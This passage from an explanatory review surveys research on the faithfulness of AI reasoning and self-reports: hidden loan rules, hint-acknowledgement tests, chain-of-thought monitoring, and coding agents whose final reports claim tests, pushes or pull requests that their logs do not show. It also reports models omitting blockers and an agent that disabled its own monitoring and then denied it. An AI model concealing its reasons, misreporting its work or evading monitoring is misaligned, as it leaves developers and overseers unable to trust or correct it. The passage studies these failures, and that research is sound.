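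The loan task came from an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, who made a model summarise each applicant without naming a nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The model learned to write favourable summaries for applicants of one nationality and unfavourable ones for applicants of the other. A detector enforced the ban on naming nationality, whereas the model in Arditi and colleagues' version did not mention nationality even though nothing enforced this.

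### Rules that a loan officer could openly cite

A chat model's earlier training may discourage it from citing nationality, so Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned every rule except the one that approved only applicants with no more than a high school degree. Its reasoning still seldom used the deciding attribute, except under the rule that approved applicants with a positive net income. Education and occupation are acceptable reasons to cite in a loan decision, so reluctance to mention sensitive attributes cannot be the whole explanation.

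The researchers suggest the simpler explanation that reinforcement can only strengthen reasoning the model already produces. Training tended to make responses that used an attribute modestly more common if they had been correct more often before training, and modestly rarer if they had been correct less often.

Even the low rates may overstate how often the model revealed its rule. When the rule approved only people who spent more than they earned, the model called small deficits negligible and small surpluses dangerously thin. The judge correctly counted this as using net income, but a reader of any single response would have thought that a surplus counted in a person's favour and that this one was too small.

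Arditi and colleagues point out that comparing approval rates by nationality would expose the original rule at once, but only if someone already suspected nationality. They tested one model and only rules that need no intermediate steps.

### Unable to state the rule, or merely silent?

Arditi and colleagues did not ask their model what rule it was following, so it may have been able to state the rule. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd (2026) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without written steps, and asked them what rule they were following. Most of this training was supervised, meaning the models learned from correct answers rather than rewards.

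In the table-lookup task, the model sees one table that gives a number for each Greek letter and another that gives a colour for each number. It then receives two letters and must name a colour. To find the colour, the model has to subtract the smaller letter's number from the larger one's and look up the result. If alpha is 9, beta is 4 and the colour for 5 is green, the answer is green. The instructions never mention subtraction. Every example has new tables, so the model cannot memorise the answers and must almost certainly compute the difference. A correct explanation should therefore mention the subtraction.

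The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess, and the model had to give the first move of the solution. Ryd also invented a game on a four-by-four board in which each player has one piece and can capture only from certain squares. An easy task, sorting a list of numbers, served as a comparison.

After each answer, Ryd asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, he also asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the true rules and scored the replies.

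The models got better at all the tasks, but they could correctly explain their answers only for sorting. In the invented game, they made up rules, such as one about the square between the two pieces. They could state the sorting rule, though unreliably, and they may have guessed it. In a variant of the table task where the rule was to add the two numbers, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had given the same answer about as often before training, which shows how easily a guess can pass for self-knowledge.

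Ryd then trained the models by reinforcement on the invented game and let them reason before moving. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. gpt-oss-20b wrote throughout training that it did not know the rules.

The models seem to have been unable to answer rather than unwilling, since they were asked directly and had no reason to withhold the answer. But the training also damaged their ability to discuss the tasks. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer questions about chess with moves. They had also learned narrowly. A model trained to sort lists was notably worse at inserting one new number into a sorted list. A model trained on more varied versions of a task might explain itself better.

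In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) separate detecting an influence from disclosing it more cleanly. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and trained models to predict, yes or no, whether the insertion had changed their answer. The predictions were close to chance before training and had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.66 with the truth afterwards. When the researchers then asked the same models to explain their answers, the models often wrote that the word had made no difference, even though they could now detect its influence. Before training, they apparently could not detect it.

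### Planted hints

In the loan study, the researchers knew the rule because they had trained it in. A hint test gives similar knowledge about an ordinary model. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and looks for cases where the model switches to that option. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}.$$

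The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward. The models came to use the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

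Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

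DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. His own results varied considerably with the scoring method. One method had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any response containing telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

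| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

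For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the same responses. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the option as if it had worked out the answer independently. Phrase matching counts this as an acknowledgement, but the response would mislead a reader looking for the cause of the switch. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's standard.

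An engineer who reads only the final answers would miss most acknowledgments of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, models acknowledged it in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to use hints while writing other reasons for its answers. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned the hints.

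### Is reasoning text an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from such results that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They argue that an explanation's steps must be sound, that its conclusion must depend on those steps, and that it must disclose all the relevant causes. The loan model's text meets the second requirement reasonably well but fails the third.

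Their review covers several other kinds of failure. In one experiment, researchers rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models picked up the pattern and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but they never mentioned the position in their reasoning. In another, a model miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without noting the change. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining a rough estimate of the total with remembered patterns, but when asked how, it described the carrying method taught in schools.

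Barez and colleagues suspect a structural cause. A transformer does many computations in parallel, and several of them may lead to the same answer, so a single written argument, which presents one step after another, can describe at most part of the computation. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

Barez and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning can lead engineers to fix the wrong fault. Suppose a self-driving car detects a cyclist but mistakes the cyclist for a fixed sign, and writes that the road is clear. An engineer who believed the text would look for a failure in detection, when the fault was in classification. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, Barez and colleagues found that 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. They recommend keeping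 the text for communication and testing it by changing a step, for example, and seeing whether the answer changes.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, replied that hint tests set the wrong standard, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. METR was more interested in cases where the model needs to reason in writing to do what an observer wants to detect. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) therefore uses clues that take some work to decipher. One clue, a record of a software change, gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase, so the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters to get 4,056.

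They paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose whole-number answers were too hard to guess, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. They also measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing, and classed the clue as requiring text if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

With such clues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B produced 21,272 pieces of reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly neither show its main steps nor mention the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests. Reasoning that shows the clue's calculation but attributes it to a dream would pass. When METR passed only reasoning that mentioned the clue, the models were not reliable even with complex clues.

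METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each problem and the model's reasoning, without the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial, but it wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. If one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the flagged runs would be honest. The test may have been easier than real monitoring, because the models using clues were working on problems they could not solve, and a capable reader can often see that a derivation does not lead to its answer. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often.

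The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues deny that the text fully explains what caused a model's behaviour, and METR does not claim that it does. METR's result covers behaviour that requires written steps, which fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that the text tracks a model's answer more closely on hard questions. The loan model can sort applicants by nationality without written steps, so METR's result gives no reason to expect the model's text to reveal its rule. Ryd's result with an invented game does not contradict METR's, because his models had also learned to play the game without writing anything.

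### Rewarding explanations that name the cause

Cheah and colleagues tried to train models directly to disclose what influenced their answers. For example, a question might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and ask why. The model answers that Jordan wanted to help. When a program inserts the word "secretly" into the question, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Since nothing else in the question changed, the word must have caused the new answer, and a faithful explanation of that answer should mention it.

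Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be the answers before and after the insertion. The method defines

$$I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Y' \neq Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the insertion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and rewards the explanation with 1 if $M = I$ and 0 if not. A model therefore loses by omitting a word that mattered and also by mentioning one that did not. Half of the training examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would earn only half the reward.

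The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way, some on inserted words and others on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across a set of questions. This correlation was near zero before training.

| Insertion | Llama3.1-8B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
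| User's opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If a model mentions the insertion about half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that roughly 83% of its explanations are right, and 0.404 means about 70%. The scores held up on question sets the models had not trained on. However, the paper gives the same two figures for opinions when it reports how well models predicted the influence after supervised training. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one pair may be an error.

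Disclosure transferred poorly from one type of insertion to the other. Llama3.1-8B trained on single words reached 0.178 on opinions. Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer, and training on opinions did not help with words. A model trained to disclose the influences its designers thought of may therefore fail to disclose others.

### Does a better score mean a truer report?

Rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its self-reports can make them less informative, because the model can learn to write acceptable reports without changing how it makes decisions.

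Cheah and colleagues looked for two such shortcuts. Their models did not copy more of the question, which would have made them more likely to mention the right word, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name a harmless word, but they also leave out context that a reader might need. The program that detected mentions searched for forms of the inserted word, so it would miss a paraphrase and would credit a sentence that named the word only to dismiss it.

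A more serious problem is that the program identified the influential insertions only once, using the model before training. Some of those insertions may have stopped flipping the model's answer during training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the score could have risen partly because the model's decisions moved towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift or whether the models became worse at answering the questions.

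The model also writes its explanation after the answer, in response to a separate prompt that already contains the answer. The method can teach a model to name a cause, but the explanation is not causally faithful, because changing it could not affect a decision already made. In the loan model, by contrast, the text largely controlled the decision but concealed where the decision came from.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving a model's score on one measure of faithfulness also improves its scores on others, as it should if the measures capture the same property. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, they sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with one measure, trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones, and then applied the other measures.

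Four of the measures alter the text by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no real effect, about half would improve by chance. A fifth measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this measure improved the text-based measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the gains were small. On the science questions, even training directly on the unlearning measure raised it by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

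Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a broader objective. They propose training models to be self-consistent, which includes making a model's descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour on related inputs. In one version, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures ordinary performance, $\phi$ is 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For a chain of thought, the program would change whatever the text called decisive and check that the answer changed accordingly.

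This would expose the loan model's inconsistency. The model's stated reason for rejecting the American is a $1,090 deficit, so the program would change the deficit to a surplus, and the model would still reject him. Training could then remove the inconsistency by making the model cite nationality, which would make its explanation more accurate, or by making it judge applicants on their deficits, which would correct its behaviour. Pres and colleagues treat both as legitimate uses of consistency, but an engineer who saw only a higher score would not know which had happened.

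The model could also write that it had "weighed all the circumstances" without naming a deciding factor, which would leave the program nothing to change. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that overcautious answers can satisfy a consistency measure without being useful, and suggest also training for helpfulness and specificity. They argue for the approach but do not test it on explanations, so how well that safeguard works is still unknown. Switching the applicant's nationality would reveal the loan model's rule however vague the text became, but the program would have to try nationality without a clue from the text.

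## Coding agents: the plan, the log and the final report

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "open this file" or "run this command". The surrounding software carries out each request and logs it. When the agent finishes, it writes the developer a message about what it did. The log makes the agent's statements about its actions easier to test than the loan model's stated reason, which a program can test only by changing the application and running the model again.

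*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with agents on their own projects. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

### Three records of one session

A session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent says it will do, either in a message ("I'll read the config, then update the handler") or in a task list that some agents keep. The log is the sequence of tool calls, recorded by the software rather than the agent. The report is the agent's final message.

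Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any chain-of-thought text, typically about 40 characters, so the plans come mostly from task lists and messages to the developer.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the written plans into steps and the reports into claims. Programs then sorted every step, claim and tool call into one of six types:

- READ: inspecting files or searching
- WRITE: creating or editing files
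- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetching something from the internet
- ORCHESTRATE: managing the task list or helper agents
- OTHER

This turns each record into a sequence of types, which a program can compare with the other two.

### Divergence, omission and repair

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the way a program handles dates. The agent says it will read the code, correct it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one, downloads a page of documentation and stops. Its final message is "I fixed the date handling and ran the tests."

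| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan $P$ | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log $L$ | READ, READ, WRITE, NETWORK |
| Report $R$ | WRITE, EXECUTE |

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of planned steps, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. For this plan and log, that subsequence is READ, WRITE, so the divergence is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$.

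Omission is the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

$$\text{Om} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of logged actions that some claim refers to}}{|L|}.$$

The report's claim about fixing the dates refers to the edit, but no action in the log corresponds to its claim about the tests. The report therefore covers one in four of the logged actions, an omission rate of 3/4.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. It uses the share of the report that appears, in order, in each of the other records:

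$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}.$$

Both of the report's claims appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. A positive figure means the report is closer to what the agent said it would do than to what it did. Here the figure is positive because one claim is false, but a positive figure can have other causes.

### How much a report leaves out

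On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Much of the omission is unavoidable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read.

The scoring method raises the measured omission rate. Each claim can match at most one action, so "updated the date format in all twelve modules" gets credit for a single edit. A report that makes four claims about a session of 59 actions will have an omission rate of at least 93%, however good it is. The median across all sessions was 94.9%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their omission figures conservative because the language model matched the harder claims leniently, which could only raise the number of actions counted as mentioned. However, the limit of one action per claim lowers that number.

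They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of the log that the list covered. A perfect list scores 1. The average score was 0.20 and the median 0.14, which is why they say a reader of the report recovers about a fifth of the log.

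A short list limits this score too. A list of four correct actions gets $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13$ against a log of 59 actions. The instructions also told the model not to fill in steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, though an experienced developer would fill them in without thinking. But the score ignores which files the agent touched, so a list with the right number of edits to the wrong files would get full marks.

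Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted lines the agent had written. This difference was statistically reliable in the regression, although according to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on later correction. The difference is too small for omission to be a useful sign of a bad session.

A more useful figure would count only the actions that a developer needs to know about. About 0.3% of the tool calls (1,148) were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Leaving one of these out of a report matters far more than leaving out a file search, but both count equally towards omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not say how often the reports mentioned these commands.

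### How often agents abandon their plans

Of the 5,851 sessions, 2,646 had both a log and a plan that the software could recover. In these, the average divergence was 0.36, and the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

Two errors bias this estimate in opposite directions. First, an agent can appear to abandon a step it never proposed. A person checked 171 extracted steps against the agents' own words and could not find 33 of them. Some of the 33 came from an agent's description of a fix, which the language model had turned into an intention. Second, some abandoned steps go uncounted, because a plan to run the tests counts as carried out if the agent ran any command at all.

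An agent's plan is also hard to identify, because its task list and its messages can describe different plans. In 535 sessions the agent stated plans in both, and the two agreed poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275. Agents tended to write the task list early, in the terms of the developer's request, and the messages later, after reading the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the task lists and messages.

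By their count, 87% of the agents' actions were in no stated plan, but they do not take this as evidence that agents mostly improvise. The median plan had six steps, so an agent that carried out each step once in a session of 59 actions would still have 53 actions, or 90%, that matched no planned step.

Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had diverged a lot from its plan, so divergence was not a sign of bad work. An agent that finds an unexpected bug should change its plan. The plan may still have influenced what the agent did, since it stayed in the agent's input, but nobody tested this by altering the plans.

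### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. Reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the log. However, repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). The median repair was negative in sessions where the agent followed its plan exactly. When the agent departed furthest from its plan, the report usually resembled the plan more than the log.

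Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument in the 1980s that people use plans as a resource rather than obeying them, and make their actions look planned when they describe them afterwards. In their view, coding agents do the same in writing.

Part of the correlation, though, follows from the definitions. Anything that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, unless it is one of the steps that the agent skipped. It follows that

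$$\text{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\text{Div}.$$

If divergence is zero, repair cannot be positive, whatever the report contains, and the highest possible repair score rises with divergence. The date-handling example is at this limit, since $\tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, and 95% of the effect remained, but the limit applies at any length. Recalculating the scores with each session given a report from another session would show how much correlation the arithmetic produces by itself, but they report no such comparison.

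The six types may add to the problem. Programs sorted the plan and the report by their wording, but sorted the log by the names of tools and commands. In one of the paper's examples, text searches run from the command line are labelled EXECUTE in the log, although searching is supposed to be READ. Suppose an agent writes "I'll search the test files", searches them from the command line and reports "I searched the test files". If the programs label the words READ and the command EXECUTE, divergence is 1 and repair is +1, the highest possible scores, even though the agent did what it said and reported it correctly. This mismatch would raise both measures in the same sessions, which is the pattern the study found.

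The median session has four claims, so the index can also take only a few values in most sessions. The correlation of 0.55 is therefore suggestive, but much of it may result from how the researchers measured it.

### "All tests pass"

The individual cases are more persuasive. The researchers checked claims against the log of the same session to see whether any action supported them. Three of the claims below are about sharing code with colleagues. Pushing sends changes to the project's shared copy, and a pull request (PR) is a request for others to review and accept them.

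| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches through test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a check of what had changed, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspection of an automated build and its settings, but no new pull request | No |
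| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a review comment | Yes |

In many of the unsupported cases, the agent reported a result without taking the action that would produce or confirm it. In others, it gave a number, such as "modified 39 files", that could not be confirmed from the log. About a third of all the claims were about outcomes. Developers most need to check these claims, but often cannot do so directly from a log of actions.

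Comparing only the six types would miss the first of these errors. A program would probably label a claim about tests EXECUTE. The log contains several EXECUTE actions, so Repair would treat the claim as matching the log, even though all of those actions are searches. A reader would have to look at the commands to see that no test ran.

A claim that the log doesn't support may still be true. The log covers only one session, and pull request 117 may have been opened in an earlier one. Tests can also run automatically on another machine. But the developer has no evidence for the claim from this session.

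The frequency of such claims is uncertain. Matching rules settled 45% of the claims, usually because the claim named a file or a command, and a language model judged most of the rest. A person then judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts, and the two agreed on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, and the person accepted 36.

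By the automatic method, 35.3% of all claims lacked support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the true figure is higher, because the judge was lenient, and they draw no conclusions from the 35.3%. The person rejected 64% of the sample, but that rate can't be applied to all claims either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules had failed to classify, and the researchers had balanced it across the model's verdicts.

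### Why a false report is not proof of intent

None of these measures shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone. Repair compares the order of a few action types. Omission counts what a summary leaves out, and every summary leaves something out. Even "All tests pass" has several possible explanations. The model may have read the tests and concluded that the code would pass them, it may have learned that reports on finished work usually end with such a sentence, or, in a long session, it may no longer have had the relevant messages in its input. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that models may have learned to write coherent stories, or may use the plan as an outline for the summary, and say that their data cannot distinguish between such causes.

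An investigator could narrow this down by asking the agent, in a separate copy of the session, whether it ran a test command after its last edit. If it correctly answered no, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the false claim. The model could still have written the claim either for its effect on the reader or out of habit.

An agent can behave better than its predecessor but be less likely to report the problems it meets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 announcement of two new models, reports that they scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this finding among the highlights of the models'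 safety documentation, which describes the obstacles as "known".

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a shop's prices from a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is missing, so the agent makes up placeholder prices and reports "Updated the price list." The failed attempt to open the spreadsheet is only one of perhaps 59 actions, so leaving it out would barely register as an omission, but it is the one action the developer has to know about. Without it, the developer may look for the cause of the wrong prices in the code that displays them.

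OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle but did not do so by default, unlike the models that learned an invented board game and could not state its rules even when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", but an omission that an instruction can prevent may be a reporting habit, and it would take separate evidence to show that the models intended to deceive.

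Agents can also deny what they did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent removed a program's monitoring while moving the program to a new version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

### What to check first in a report

Since the log exists whatever the agent writes, a developer can treat the report as a list of things to look up. Some claims deserve attention before others:

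1. For a claim about a result, find the action that checked it. If the report says that the tests pass, the log should contain a test run after the last edit, and the output of that run should show that they passed. A run before the last edit says nothing about the final code.
2. Look for failed commands and missing files, then see whether the report mentions them. If it does not, find out what the agent did instead.
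3. For a push, a pull request or a message to someone else, look for the command that did it, or open the shared copy of the project and see.
4. Compare the plan with the log, and check whether the report claims any step that the agent skipped. In the date-handling example, this leads straight to the missing test run.
5. If the agent says that it left something alone, search the log for that file or setting. One edit is enough to refute the claim.
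6. Search for commands that are hard to undo, even if the report gives no reason to suspect any.

A developer can usually put off checking files that the agent read but did not mention. These files are part of the 90% that reports leave out, but they seldom change what the developer should do next.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that the software which displays a report should mark every claim about an outcome that no action in the log verifies. Their judge would be a poor choice for this, since it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected. A simple search of the log for the project's test command would have shown that "All tests pass" should be marked.

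## Do explanations help anyone find and fix faults?

A developer can check a coding agent's report against its log, but that doesn't show whether the report helps anyone find a fault. Most experiments on fault-finding have tested explanations made by a separate tool, such as generated images or selected video clips, rather than the agent's own words.

### Finding a fault from pictures and clips

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee and had to work out why. The robot was a Dreamer agent, like Somniloquy's, in a modified version of the game Crafter. The recipes used ingredients such as lava, so nobody could rely on knowing how to make coffee.

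The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then altered one thing in it. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw an image beside each snapshot showing what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action. Participants named the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

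The images came from a reverse world model, which predicts backwards in time, unlike Dreamer's usual one. It computes $P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the probability of an earlier state $s_t$ given the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.

Suppose the robot walks away when the user wanted it to use the stove. The usual model predicts the state after using the stove, and the reverse model works back to a state that would normally come before it, perhaps with the stove in its usual place. A decoder turns this earlier state into an image. The agent puts nothing into words, and the calculation doesn't check whether the policy would use the stove in the scene shown.

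| What the researchers changed | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the images also reported more trust in the agent, more satisfaction and less mental effort. They averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 for the others, but the difference was not significant.

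This is strong evidence that an explanation can help people name a cause, but the task suited the images unusually well. The agents had trained in only one kitchen, so an image of what they expected probably looked much like that kitchen before the change. Participants who saw the image could compare it with the snapshot and spot the difference, while the other group had no picture of the original kitchen. A third group with ordinary screenshots of the original kitchen would have shown how much of the benefit depended on the agent's world model. Every cause was also a visible change in the room, and an image might not reveal other causes, such as a badly chosen reward.

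Images had already helped people find a fault in an agent. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues in which an agent played *Space Invaders* but couldn't see its own ship's position because those pixels were masked. The study used counterfactual images, which show how the game would have to differ for the agent to choose another move. These images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. They can expose a blind spot because a feature the agent can't see has no effect on its choice.

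*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) tested a tool that lets people search for clips of an agent's behaviour, such as a car starting in one lane and ending in another. The researchers planted a fault in a driving agent. Whenever the car was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, control switched to a second policy meant to cause a collision. Thirteen graduate students tried to identify this trigger. Eight could search for clips, and the other five had a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had chosen for importance and variety.

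The students first saw two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. Four of the five students with fixed clips suggested the correct one, but only two of the eight who could search did. The students then used their tools to check their suggestions. Four of the eight who could search ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. Three students with fixed clips had rejected the correct trigger for an answer that was only partly right.

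The groups were too small to show which tool is better, and no group worked without a tool. The students' accounts suggest that searching helped because they could look for cases that would prove a guess wrong, such as the car being above another car in a different lane. A written self-report usually gives an engineer one account of a run and no such cases, unless the engineer can change the report and run the agent again, as with DaxDucks.

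### Feeling sure and being right

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested whether a model's own explanations help people predict its answers, rather than find its faults. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that required general knowledge and explained its answers. Twenty-eight people then predicted how it would answer altered versions of the questions, first without its explanations and then with them, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

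Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough that it may be due to chance or practice. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, more than a quarter of the scale.

The benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
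| Added a supporting fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Participants' notes help explain the pattern. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, readers had no basis for predicting the model's answer. Some explanations also contained a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer. For example, one reader noticed that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would judge police work dangerous.

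Unwarranted confidence can hinder debugging because an engineer who feels sure of a wrong cause may stop looking for the right one. Trust and accuracy rose together in the coffee study, but with GPT-4's explanations, confidence rose while accuracy barely improved.

People's confidence may match the evidence better when they can test their ideas. In the driving study, Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight searchers had changed their confidence for good reasons. Four of the six became less confident, either because a clip contradicted their guess or because they realised they hadn't found the exact trigger. One searcher became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample.

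The GPT-4 study also used language models as readers. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they helped people. On the questions that people had answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. An explanation that helps a language model may therefore not help a person much.

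### Measuring the repair

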